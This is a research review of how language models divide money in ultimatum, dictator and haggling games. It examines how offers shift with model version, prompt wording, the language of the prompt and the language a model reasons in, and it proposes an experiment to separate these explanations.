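*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of estimates for the dictator game. It tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In its version of the game, the recipient could refuse the gift, but the dictator then kept everything and so had no reason to fear a refusal. Most of the models favoured offers near half. Gemma 3 consistently gave nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick mostly gave close to nothing.

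Here too, the share given depended on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.1 gave about 1% when it advised "Player A", 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and 44% when the prompt described the game from outside and then told it to be Player A. The size of the sum made almost no difference.

Cook and colleagues then fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula to the offers. The formula has a penalty for each dollar a player is ahead (β, or guilt) and another for each dollar behind (α, or resentment). Cook and colleagues swap the two letters and report logarithms, so the figures below are converted. They estimated a guilt of 1.48 and a resentment of 1.82 for Microsoft's Phi 4. They used 0.42 and 0.49, from a 2022 meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, as the human benchmark.

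Suppose Phi 4 divides $100 and gives away $30. It keeps $70 and is $40 ahead, so its satisfaction is 70 − 1.48 × 40, or about 11. An equal split gives 50 with no penalty. The same calculation for other gifts, with both sets of values, looks like this:

| Gift | Satisfaction, Phi 4's values | Satisfaction, human values |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −48 | 58 |
| $30 | 11 | 53 |
| $50 | 50 | 50 |
| $60 | 4 | 30 |

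An equal split is clearly best for the player with Phi 4's values, while keeping everything is best with the human values. Swapping the two human benchmark figures wouldn't change that result, because both are below 0.5, the point at which giving half becomes worthwhile. Of the nine models with guilt estimates, eight were between 1.5 and 3.7, and Llama 4 Maverick was at 0.17. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its answers never varied.

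The exact sizes of these numbers are not reliable, because the fit also includes random noise in the choice, and offers in a game with a fixed total are not enough to determine guilt, resentment and noise separately. For Phi 4, a guilt of 1.48, a resentment of 1.82 and a noise level of 0.31 predict exactly the same proportions of each offer as a guilt of 0.81, a resentment of 0.24 and a noise level of 0.1. Guilt is above 0.5 and above the human figure in both cases, so that part of the finding holds. Resentment could be well above or well below the human figure.

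Rejections give better evidence about resentment, and they suggest that it is low in these models. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* found that Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer. Its estimated resentment was 0.45, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 in people, and its estimated guilt was 0.54, compared with 0.2 to 0.3. Most of the models that Araujo and Uhlig tested would also accept less than 20%. These models make generous offers and rarely reject low ones, so a study that looks only at offers would miss part of how they differ from people.

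A preference for equal splits of cash may not extend to other kinds of division. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models and people allocation problems in which the most equal outcome could conflict with efficiency. In one of these problems, people chose the equal allocation in 33% of answers, more often than any other. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers, and the other models never did. When two players divide $100, an equal split doesn't reduce the total and 50 is an obvious number, so a model can answer "50" without any general aversion to inequality.

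### Differences between versions

A result for "GPT" or "Gemini" may not hold for the next version. In the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, all the models received the same prompts, so versions can be compared directly. In the ultimatum game, OpenAI's models offered 28% (GPT-3.5 Turbo), 23% (GPT-4), 34% (GPT-4o) and 45% (GPT-5.1). In the dictator game, the same models gave 14%, 49%, 46% and 31%. Google's ultimatum offers rose from 2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 38% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap almost as large as any between developers. Newer versions offered more in the ultimatum game, except for GPT-4, but their dictator gifts showed no consistent trend.

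Even one version of a model can make very different default offers under different prompts. *Uncovering the fairness of AI* (Dodivers and Rafai, 2025) cites Brookins and DeBacker's earlier finding that ChatGPT-3.5 tended to give away half in a standard dictator game. With the Indian instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave between 6% and 21%, depending on the stake. Someone comparing models tested with different prompts could easily mistake a difference in prompts for a difference in models.

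No published study appears to report ultimatum or dictator offers from a named model released in 2026. The newest named models in these studies came out in 2025. Gu's chatbots may have been running newer ones, but products such as ChatGPT change their underlying model over time. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tests more recent models, such as GPT-5.4, and varies the wording of its prompts, but it uses games about shared resources and joint contributions instead of ultimatum or dictator games.

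### How far harmless rewording moves an offer

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested how stable the default is. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator-game instructions by hand and ran each ten times on eight models. They also varied the sum, the unit and the system prompt. Some system prompts were a single line, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and others were long texts attributed to commercial chatbots.

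An equal split was the most common offer, but some models kept to it much more consistently than others. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly moved from half under any variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini and, to a lesser extent, Mixtral were erratic. Gemini's offers changed sharply with small changes in wording, and it gave away far more when the prompt called the unit "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin". When models didn't offer half, they usually offered more, though Qwen 2.5 more often offered less.

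Short system prompts made little difference except with Mixtral. The long DeepSeek and Grok prompts made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini much more generous, while the Claude prompt had no significant effect. This could affect studies of culture because chatbot websites may add long system prompts that researchers never see, while researchers who call a model from a program usually write short ones.

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested five models on seven tasks, including both bargaining games. They described the same game in many ways while keeping the payoffs the same, for example calling the proposer "Player A" in one description and "Employee 47" in another. They used some of the descriptions to fit a rule that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs, then tested the rule on a description they had held back. A rule fitted to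 the held-back description itself often predicted better, so part of the behaviour depended on the wording. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was more consistent than the other models.

Very small changes to a prompt can change offers substantially. Polachek and colleagues ran an ultimatum prompt with and without the added sentence "Respond as if you are human," although the prompt already opened with almost the same instruction. Adding the sentence raised Kimi K1.5's offers by an estimated 30 points, Opus 4.1's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15. It lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 7 and left GPT-5.1's unchanged. For comparison, the lowest and highest average offers among the 15 small-scale societies differ by 32 points.

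The number used for the sum also affects the offer. In the dictator game, GPT-5.1 gave away 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 rupees and 47% of 200,000 rupees. A translator who converts $100 into 15,000 yen could therefore change a model's offer for reasons unrelated to culture.

If a study uses only one wording, it can show a cultural shift only when the shift is larger than the spread that harmless rewording produces in the same model. Repeating that wording 1,000 times doesn't measure the spread. If ten neutral versions of a prompt give default offers between 35% and 50%, a single Japanese-student prompt that gives 42% is no evidence of a shift.

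A better design is to add the label to all ten versions of the prompt and compare each version's offer with and without it. If the label lowers the offer by 4 points on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error is 3/√10, or about 1 point. The shift is then fairly secure for that model, even though offers vary by 15 points across the wordings.

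## Changing the language in which the model bargains

Few studies change the language of a bargaining game while keeping its rules fixed. Searches found none that does so with the one-shot ultimatum or dictator game in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Spanish, German or any other language, though some may exist. A review of 12 published experiments by Wang and colleagues lists seven design choices that differ between studies, such as temperature and persona, but prompt language is not one of them. The closest evidence comes from haggling over second-hand goods in Korean and from an ultimatum game, played in three Indian languages, that lets players keep bargaining after the first offer.

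### An ultimatum game with several turns

Sinha and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku play each other in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati at a temperature of 0.7. Each model played each of the others in both roles, which makes 12 pairings. Each pairing played three games 30 times in each language, for a total of 4,320 games. The researchers prompted the models to give a short rationale for each move but not to reason step by step.

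The games come from NegotiationArena, a testbed that Bianchi and colleagues published in 2024. In its ultimatum game, the proposer suggests how to divide 100 units of a made-up currency. Unlike in the one-shot human experiments, the players can negotiate over several turns before one of them makes a final decision. The first offers in the table can't be compared directly with human averages, because a proposer who starts low may expect to improve the offer later.

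| Language | First offer | Games ending in a deal | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff | Turns* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3% | 93.1% | 62.1 | 36.3 | 2.55 |
| Gujarati | 43.2% | 84.4% | 58.6 | 35.3 | 3.10 |
| Hindi | 45.1% | 88.3% | 59.4 | 37.0 | 3.04 |
| Punjabi | 38.0% | 86.7% | 63.3 | 33.4 | 3.14 |

*For the Indian languages, the English average plus the difference that the paper reports.

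With this many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, so Sinha and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Four results remained significant. First offers in Punjabi were 5 to 7 points lower than in each of the other languages. Players reached a deal less often in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, while the smaller drop in Hindi was not significant (p = 0.058). Games lasted about half a turn longer in all three Indian languages than in English. Proposers earned more in Punjabi than in Gujarati, but neither player's payoff in any of the Indian languages differed significantly from that player's payoff in English.

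The Gujarati result is the most informative for anyone planning a one-shot study. Proposers opened with almost exactly the same offer as in English, yet 304 of the 360 games ended in a deal, compared with 335 in English. The difference arose after the first offer, so a study that recorded only offers would have missed it. It's unclear which player was responsible, because both players switched to Gujarati.

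The payoff figures are hard to interpret. If a rejection leaves both players with nothing, their average payoffs can't add up to more than the pot multiplied by the share of games that ended in a deal. But they add up to 98 units in English, where 93% of games ended in a deal, and 94 units in Gujarati, where 84% did. The paper doesn't explain the excess. Perhaps the program credited the proposer with the money in some games that ended without a deal, which would inflate the proposer's payoff most in the languages with the fewest deals.

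The significance tests also treat the 360 games in each language as independent, although they come from only four models. One model that opens very low in Punjabi could produce much of the 5-point gap, and the pooled averages wouldn't show it. First offers varied more in Punjabi than in English, with standard deviations of 15 and 11 points.

### Selling and trading

Language made less difference in the other two games. In the buy-sell game, the seller has a lowest acceptable price and the buyer has a highest one, with 20 units between them to divide. Sellers got an average of 7.1 of these units in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the Indian languages, but the difference wasn't significant. Almost every game ended in a deal. The only significant difference from English was that Punjabi games took longer, at 3.4 turns compared with 3.1.

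These averages also cover different numbers of games. Sinha and colleagues planned 360 for each language, but their analysis includes 350 in English and 308 in Punjabi. If the missing Punjabi games failed because the models wrote unusable replies, the remaining ones may not be typical.

In the resource-exchange game, each player starts with different amounts of two resources and can trade them. Players exchanged 16.1 units on average in English and 18.6 to 18.8 in the three Indian languages, and each difference from English was significant. Both players still ended up with about 30 units in every language, so the extra trade, which Sinha and colleagues describe as richer exploration, left neither better off. Deal rates and game length did not differ significantly between languages.

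### One added sentence, worded four ways

The Indian-language games included an instruction to speak and bargain only in the given language, ending with "Negotiate accordingly". The English games had no such instruction. "Negotiate accordingly" could encourage a model to bargain harder, or to act in ways it associates with speakers of the language. Adding the same instruction to the English games, with English as the named language, would have helped to separate the effect of the language from the effect of being told to bargain.

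Comparisons among the Indian languages avoid this problem, because their prompts differed only in the name of the language. First offers in Punjabi were 7 points lower than in Hindi, so the instruction to bargain can't explain every difference between languages. The language's name could still explain this gap if it works as a label.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered by repeating the ultimatum game with two other English versions of the added instruction and a version in the language's own script. Each cell below gives the average first offer, then the share of games that ended in a deal.

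| Added instruction | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.3%, 93% | 43.2%, 84% | 45.1%, 88% | 38.0%, 87% |
| First rewording | 41.4%, 93% | 41.7%, 78% | 42.7%, 88% | 37.4%, 70% |
| Second rewording | 43.0%, 93% | 41.6%, 73% | 46.4%, 89% | 39.1%, 76% |
| Native script | 42.8%, 92% | 44.6%, 75% | 46.0%, 84% | 41.1%, 69% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the pattern replicates and that the language of the conversation causes it. This holds for Gujarati and Punjabi, in which deals were significantly rarer than in English under every wording. The gap was usually larger than in the original version, reaching 23 points for Punjabi with the native-script instruction.

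The result for first offers is weaker. Punjabi offers were lower than English ones in all four wordings, by 5.4, 4.1, 3.9 and 1.6 points, but only the first and third gaps were significant. The two rewordings appear to have had 120 games per language instead of 360, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The native-script version had about as many games as the original, so a small sample doesn't explain why its gap was only 1.6 points. The average gap across the four wordings is 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.7. Some shift is therefore likely for these four models, but 5.4 points is probably an overestimate.

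The difference between Punjabi and Hindi is larger and more consistent. First offers in Punjabi were 7.1, 5.3, 7.3 and 4.9 points lower than in Hindi, and the difference was significant in all but the first rewording. This is the best evidence in the study that a language cue changes an offer, because the instruction to bargain was the same on both sides.

The finding that games ran longer in Indian languages than in English did not replicate. With the first rewording, length didn't differ significantly between languages, and with the second only Gujarati games were longer than English ones. With the native-script instruction, games in all three Indian languages were significantly shorter than in English, and first offers in Hindi and Gujarati were significantly higher, which was not the case with the original wording.

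The native-script version makes it unlikely that the drop in deals comes only from the model reading the word "Punjabi" or "Gujarati" in English. But that version still includes an instruction to bargain in a particular language, and the rules of the game are in English. None of the versions translates the whole prompt, so none shows what happens when a Punjabi speaker simply uses a chatbot in Punjabi.

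The paper appeared in January 2026, but the newest model it tests dates from 2024. Default offers have changed a lot between versions from the same developer, so there is little reason to expect newer models to show the same gaps.

### More deals in Korean

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, tested newer models and translated more of the prompt. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled over 12 items, including cars, bikes, phones and housing, from CraigslistBargain, a collection of negotiations based on second-hand advertisements. A model translated the listings and role descriptions into Korean, and a fluent Korean speaker checked the translations line by line. No prompt named the language to use. Both conditions kept the instructions for formatting replies in English and used an American setting with prices in dollars.

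The buyer and the seller each had a private target price. The seller opened at the listed price, and the two alternated until one accepted or walked away, up to a limit of 16 turns. Some buyers had instructions to be cooperative and concede readily, some to be headstrong and concede slowly, and the rest had neither instruction. In half of the negotiations, the seller's prompt also included a need for cash quickly. Eom and Khandwekar ran each combination three times per item, for 432 negotiations, and then repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash playing both sides. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

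| Buyer | Gemini, English | Gemini, Korean | Qwen, English | Qwen, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% | 48.6% | 63.9% |
| No persona | 25.0% | 73.6% | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% | 33.3% | 45.8% |
| All | 52.5% | 77.3% | 34.7% | 48.6% |

For Gemini, the overall gap was 25 percentage points. Eom and Khandwekar tested it more cautiously by counting the 12 items, rather than the 430 usable negotiations, as independent observations, and it was still significant (p = 0.004). Deals were more common in Korean for 11 of the items, and the other item sold every time in both languages. The evidence from Qwen is weaker because its gap of 14 points has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 29, and the models wrote in English in 12 of its Korean negotiations.

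Gemini's buyers opened with nearly the same offer in English and Korean, and the gap appeared later. To put this in dollars, suppose the buyer's target is $400 and the seller's is $500. On average, buyers' first offers were about $2 higher in Korean. Over the rest of the negotiation, sellers came down about $35 more in Korean than in English, and buyers went up about $9 less. When they reached a deal, the price averaged about $451 in English and $426 in Korean.

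The price difference doesn't show that Korean gets buyers a better bargain, because it covers only the negotiations that succeeded, and those were a different mix in each language. Only two of the 12 items produced deals under every combination of conditions, so prices can't be compared like for like.

The size of the gap in deals also depends on one odd result. When the buyer had no persona and the seller was in no hurry, only 11% of the English negotiations succeeded, compared with 50% of the Korean ones. In 28 of the 32 English failures, the buyer walked away, typically after treating its target price as a maximum. The gap might have been much smaller if the prompt had made clear whether the buyer could exceed its target.

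Eom and Khandwekar caution that translating a persona may make it stronger or weaker. "Headstrong" instructions, for instance, might come across as milder in Korean. This can't explain the rise from 11% to 50%, because neither player had a persona or an urgency instruction in that condition, but the translation of the target price or the advertisement could still have contributed to it. Since buyer and seller always used the same language, the experiment can't show whether a Korean-speaking seller would concede as much to an English-speaking buyer.

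Sellers also softened their refusals and counter-offers more often in Korean (12% of cases) than in English (4%). These figures come from another model's labels, which the researchers only spot-checked, and they don't show that politeness led to the extra deals.

Deals became rarer in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English but more common in Korean, which counts against a general effect of switching from English. The games, models and prompts also differed, so the opposite results can't be attributed to the languages alone. Sinha and colleagues' buy-sell game is closer to the Korean haggling than their ultimatum game is, but nearly every buy-sell game played in English already ended in a deal, so the deal rate could hardly have risen in another language.

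### German and Italian

*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compared English, German and Italian, and included more capable models such as GPT-5. Each model played three games against a copy of itself. The closest to the ultimatum game is Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide items, such as books and hats, that they value differently. They discuss the division for up to five turns and then submit secret proposals. If the proposals conflict, both get zero.

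The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine how often the models followed the rules with how good their deals were.

| Model | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, with reasoning | 94 | 80 | 84 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 88 | 86 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59 | 42 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 53 | 14 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 32 | 20 | 34 |

"With reasoning" means that the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Models usually scored highest in English, but Llama did better in German and GPT-5 without reasoning did slightly better in Italian. Turning reasoning on affected GPT-5's score far more than changing the language did.

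These scores are weak evidence about generosity. In half of the Deal or No Deal games, the players tried to maximise their combined total, so it made no difference how the points were split between them. In the other half, each player tried to maximise its own score, and the researchers measured whether either player could have gained without the other losing. A lopsided division can do as well on that measure as an equal one. A low score in Italian might also mean that the model broke the required format, which ended the game immediately. Published offers or shares for each player would be better evidence.

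Hakimov and colleagues also checked which language the models reasoned in. When the game was in German or Italian, the open-weight models they examined mostly wrote their messages in that language but reasoned mostly in English. Only about 6% of their reasoning was in German in the German games, and 3% was in Italian in the Italian games. Claude 4, the only commercial model in this comparison because GPT-5 doesn't show its reasoning, reasoned in the language of the game about 84% of the time. A German prompt therefore may not make a model work out its offer in German.

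Sinha and colleagues noticed something similar on a smaller scale. In their ultimatum games, between 92% and 97% of turns were in the right language, but only one of the four models, GPT-4o, consistently gave its short rationale in that language. The other three often wrote theirs in English.

### Neighbouring tasks

Language also affects how models behave in experiments on cooperation and pricing, though none of these experiments measures how a model divides a sum. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compared English with Vietnamese in a ten-round public goods game. Cooperation started at roughly 40% to 60% in both languages, but it often fell faster and ended lower in Vietnamese. The paper suggests that English prompts may bring out fairness norms more strongly, but the experiment didn't test this.

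*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models whether they would accept amounts from €0.10 to €1,000 on a user's behalf in return for an inconvenience such as a delay. Switching from English affected the answers far more than any other change to the prompt. The models often demanded much more money when prompted in French, Dutch or Chinese, and differences in the cost of living didn't explain why. Even the Llama model's answers, which hardly moved under the other changes, depended strongly on language. A model that gives consistent answers when a prompt is reworded in English may therefore still change them when the prompt is translated.

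Translation can also introduce differences that don't come from the language itself. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied the payoffs in a cooperation game by different amounts and found that the models' response depended on the language of the prompt. But the wording of the templates differed between languages, so the paper attributes the result to the particular prompts and makes no claim about culture. Bargaining studies could check for this by having several translators independently translate the same English prompt. If offers differ as much between two Hindi versions as between Hindi and English, the translator's choice of words could explain the difference between the languages.

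## Why a change of language might change an offer

The translator's choice of words is one possible reason why a model offers more in one language than in another. The training text in each language may also reflect how its speakers treat money and strangers, and a model may understand the rules or calculate less well in some languages. But many models reason in English whatever the language of the prompt, which should make the differences between languages smaller. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each leads to different predictions, so experiments could tell them apart.

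### Norms in the text

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote. Most Chinese text comes from people who grew up in Chinese-speaking societies, and some of it describes how to share money or return a favour. A prompt in Chinese makes continuations typical of that text more likely, so the model may propose a split that Chinese writers would consider proper. If this explains a change in offers, the change should appear with any competent translation and in most models trained on enough Chinese text. It should also resemble the difference between the offers that Chinese and English speakers make in the same game.

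The main evidence comes from questionnaires. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, compared models' answers to the same psychological measures in Chinese and English. In Chinese, the models gave more weight to relationships and groups, and relied more on context when explaining events. The models were GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5, and each answered every measure 100 times per language, according to a news account by Dolan (2026), *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. In one task, the models chose a pair of overlapping circles to show how close a person was to relatives or colleagues, and they chose more overlap in Chinese. They were also more likely in Chinese to recommend an insurance slogan about the family's future over one about the buyer's peace of mind.

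Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to replicate these results with eight newer models. They ran four experiments with 30 to 60 items each, while the original tasks had 4 to 21, and found no overall effect of the prompt's language. GPT-4.1's answers differed between the two languages in two of the experiments, but those of Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 did not differ in any.

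This was not an exact replication, because Sun and Wang had to write their own items, Lu and colleagues not having released theirs, and also made the models give reasons. More seriously, in one experiment they told the models, in both languages, to answer as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction in English produced answers much like those to Chinese prompts, so the instruction could have removed the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. Still, their other experiments suggest that the effect is weak or absent in many newer models.

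Even if the effect on questionnaires were reliable, we couldn't infer from it what a model offers. A bargaining game pairs the player with an anonymous stranger, and someone who feels close to family and colleagues isn't necessarily generous to strangers.

In an older study of choices about money, *Exploring the Influence of Language on Time-Reward Perceptions in Large Language Models*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-3.5 in 22 languages to choose between 1,000 units of an invented currency in a month and a larger amount later. The model chose the later reward 22% of the time on average, but 37% of the time in Malay and 7% in Russian. They drew on Chen's 2013 finding that people plan and save more if their language, like German or Mandarin, lets them talk about the future in the present tense. GPT-3.5 also chose the later reward more often in such languages, by 2.8 percentage points.

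This match with human savers is weak evidence of a norm, because the 2.8-point gap between the average of 10 languages and the average of 12 others could easily be chance. The languages ranged over 31 points, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 8 points between them and a standard error of about 3.4 points for the gap. Goli and Singh reported a much smaller error because they treated each combination of language, delay and interest rate as independent.

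The model also didn't respond to the amounts as people do. The later reward for waiting three more years ranged from 1,157 to 27,000 units, but larger rewards did not make the model systematically more patient. GPT-3.5 translated the prompts itself, so some of the differences between languages could come from its translations.

### When translation changes the game

A translation can keep every payoff the same and still suggest a different situation. In French, *offrir* is the everyday verb for giving a present, while *proposer* is closer to "propose". An ultimatum game that uses *offrir* might therefore suggest gift-giving and raise the model's offers. An effect caused by word choice in this way should vary between French translations of the same game.

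In *back-translation*, a common check on translated prompts, one person translates the prompt, another translates the result back into English, and the researchers compare the two English texts. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* used it to study how seven models rated humans and AI in English and Chinese. In English, the models rated humans higher on emotional perceptiveness, but in Chinese there was almost no difference. The back-translation showed that the Chinese term meant something closer to consideration for others, so the models had answered a slightly different question. The Chinese word for "productive" had a similar problem. Translation didn't explain every difference, because ratings of intrinsic worth, whose wording passed the check, also differed between the languages, though only just significantly (p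 = 0.049).

Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma show how much harm a translation error could do. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that runs this game between language models in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese. Two suspects under interrogation each choose option A or option B. The table gives a player's penalty, which the player wants to minimize.

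| Player's choice | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A (defect) | 6 | 0 |
| B (cooperate) | 10 | 2 |

Option A gives a player the smaller penalty whatever the other player does. But each player's penalty is 6 if both choose A and only 2 if both choose B.

Buscemi and colleagues translated the instructions by machine, and a native speaker edited each version. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, which used the same files, reports a flaw that remained after the editing. The Arabic and Chinese versions describe the numbers as penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. A selfish model that treated the numbers as rewards would always choose B, because it would get 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0. The researchers count B as cooperation, so they would record this selfish model as perfectly cooperative.

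The study kept the faulty wording so that its results would be comparable with earlier ones. It also found that the most cooperative language differed from model to model. This counts against a simple explanation based on norms, because the five models presumably learned from much of the same public text in each language.

Other results from this family of experiments contradict each other. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* matched models' moves over ten rounds to four simple strategies, one of which is to defect every time. According to the main text, models used that strategy most in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, but according to the appendix, they used it most in English and cooperated unconditionally most in Vietnamese. The two analyses may have assigned games to strategies differently, but the paper doesn't reconcile them.

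The main text suggests that the pattern may reflect cultural assumptions in the training data. The appendix attributes defection in English to individualist writing and cooperation in Vietnamese to community-oriented norms. If cultural explanations can make opposite rankings sound plausible, then a plausible cultural explanation is weak evidence for either ranking.

Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) report in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* that an earlier study by Proverbio and colleagues found more cooperation in English than in Arabic or Mandarin. The earlier study used the same five languages and may have used the same translations. The error about rewards doesn't obviously explain the earlier result, because a model that took the instruction literally would seem more cooperative in Arabic and Mandarin. None of these rankings is a sound basis for predicting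 offers in a bargaining game.

### Misunderstanding and miscalculation

Models learn from far more text in English than in Swahili or Punjabi, so they may misread rules, make arithmetic mistakes or ignore the required format more often in those two languages. If these errors explain a shift in offers, answers should also be more varied and replies more often unusable. The shift should be largest in languages with little training text and should shrink as models improve.

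Mistakes can change the average offer as well as the spread. Suppose a model working in one language confuses the amount it gives with the amount it keeps in one in ten replies. If its usual offer is 10%, those replies become offers of 90% and the average rises to 18%. If its usual offer is 40%, the average rises only to 42%, and if it usually offers half, the average stays the same. The same error rate could therefore make a selfish model look much more generous and have no visible effect on a model that prefers equal splits.

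In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how well four open-weight models solved 500 mathematics problems in seven languages. They also controlled the language in which the models reasoned. The table gives the average share of correct answers for five of the languages.

| Language of the problem | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the problem's language |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88% | 73% |
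| Chinese | 88% | 86% |
| Japanese | 85% | 66% |
| Telugu | 70% | 46% |
| Swahili | 57% | 26% |

Swahili problems were much harder for the models even when they reasoned in English, so part of the difficulty was understanding the question. Tam and colleagues translated the problems with Google Translate, which may explain some of the gap. The results don't show how often a current model would misread an ultimatum game, because dividing $100 is far easier than most of this mathematics and the models tested were released by early 2025.

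There are signs of such problems in games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku may have misread small payoffs in Vietnamese and tried to maximise its penalties. Decimals in Vietnamese are written with a comma, so a prompt that kept the English "0.6" could have added to the confusion. In Sinha and colleagues' study of Indian languages, first offers varied more in Punjabi than in English and fewer buy-sell games were usable, as would also be expected if competence in Punjabi were weaker. Competence is a less convincing explanation for the extra deals in Korean, because almost all of Gemini's negotiations were usable and its opening offers hardly differed from those in English.

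If a study counts unreadable replies as defection, a model that often breaks the answer format in Arabic can seem less cooperative in Arabic for that reason alone. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* recorded defection after three failed attempts to get a readable choice, but it limited this distortion by capping such cases at 2% of decisions in each run.

### Reasoning in English

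Models that reason before they answer often reason in English. Tam and colleagues found that in over 90% of cases, the larger models they tested, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoned in a different language from the one they answered in. For Japanese and Korean prompts, the models they studied reasoned either in the prompt's language or in a more common one such as Chinese. For Swahili and Telugu prompts, the models reasoned in English.

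*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) describes three stages of multilingual reasoning. The model understands the question, often by translating it, then reasons in its dominant language and answers in the language of the prompt. If a model works out its offers in English, they should differ less between prompt languages, and the differences should grow if researchers make it reason in the language of the prompt.

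Tam and colleagues developed a way to steer which language a model reasons in. They wrote the first word or two of its reasoning, such as "Okay" for English or "Primero" for Spanish, and let the model continue. The models mostly stayed in that language. Reasoning in English roughly halved the gap in accuracy between languages on the mathematics test, from 60 points when the models reasoned in the language of the problem to 31 points. The same may not hold for measures other than accuracy.

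A test with offensive prompts suggests that reasoning in English may not remove differences in behaviour, as distinct from accuracy. Tam and colleagues measured how often models gave a toxic reply. Changing the reasoning language moved this rate by one percentage point or less in six of seven languages, with Russian the exception. Changing the prompt language had a larger effect. When the models reasoned in English, the rate still ranged from 0.8% for Telugu prompts to 12.3% for Spanish ones. Some of that range could reflect differences in how well toxic text is detected in each language, but the results give little reason to expect identical offers across prompt languages once a model reasons in English.

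Their test of cultural knowledge adds little support for the idea that the reasoning language matters. The test covered daily life and etiquette in 30 countries and regions. Using the local language instead of English raised scores by 1 point in southern Europe and by 3 points in Oceania. The gain in Oceania is hard to interpret, since English is the main language of Australia and New Zealand.

Translation errors can also arise when a model reasons in English. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English but sometimes mistranslate the question and make errors they would probably have avoided in the original language. For example, a model might translate *proposer* in a French prompt as "give" in its reasoning. Researchers would need to read the reasoning as well as the prompt to catch this.

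Hakimov and colleagues found that open-weight models reasoned in English when playing bargaining games in German and Italian, but nobody seems to have tested whether this makes offers more similar across languages.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An experiment could start with the one-shot ultimatum and dictator games in English and Hindi, using points instead of dollars or rupees. The researchers would write four neutral English versions and have a different translator translate each into Hindi. Other translators would then translate the Hindi back into English without seeing the original, which should catch errors such as an instruction to maximise a penalty.

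Testing several translations of a prompt shows how much of a difference in offers comes from wording. Suppose four English versions give average offers of 46%, 47%, 49% and 50%, and four Hindi versions give 38%, 41%, 44% and 45%. The averages are 48% and 42%, and the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it is fairly reliable for that model. But a study with only one version in each language could have reported a difference anywhere from 1 to 12 points.

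Researchers could test whether the model understands the rules by asking how much it keeps if it gives 30 of the 100 points, and what each player gets after a rejection. They should ask in a separate conversation, because the questions could change the offer. English prompts need the same check. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative", whatever the size of the payoffs. The study doesn't establish why, but the models may have misread the two options.

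The researchers would also run each prompt twice, once with the model made to reason in English and once in Hindi. To do this, they would have to write the start of the model's reasoning themselves, which usually requires an open-weight model.

Researchers could also give each prompt with and without a nationality label, such as "You are from India". Suppose the label lowers the English offer from 48% to 43%. If Hindi changes the offer mainly by suggesting India, adding the label to a Hindi prompt should change little, because the prompt already contains that cue. If the Hindi and English offers differ because of the translation instead, the label should lower the Hindi offer by about 5 points as well.

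*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports a mental health study with a crossed design like this. GPT-4o rated how depressed a person in a story was. Its ratings were about 1.5 points lower in Chinese than in English, but about 2.3 points higher when the story was about Chinese people in China than when it was about Americans. The Chinese language and a Chinese identity had opposite effects, so the language was not simply acting as a hidden identity label. A bargaining study would instead give the identity to the model itself.

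The experiment combines two languages, four versions, two reasoning languages and two label conditions, so it needs 32 prompts per game. Running each prompt 100 times produces 3,200 replies per model for each game. The table shows which results would support each explanation.
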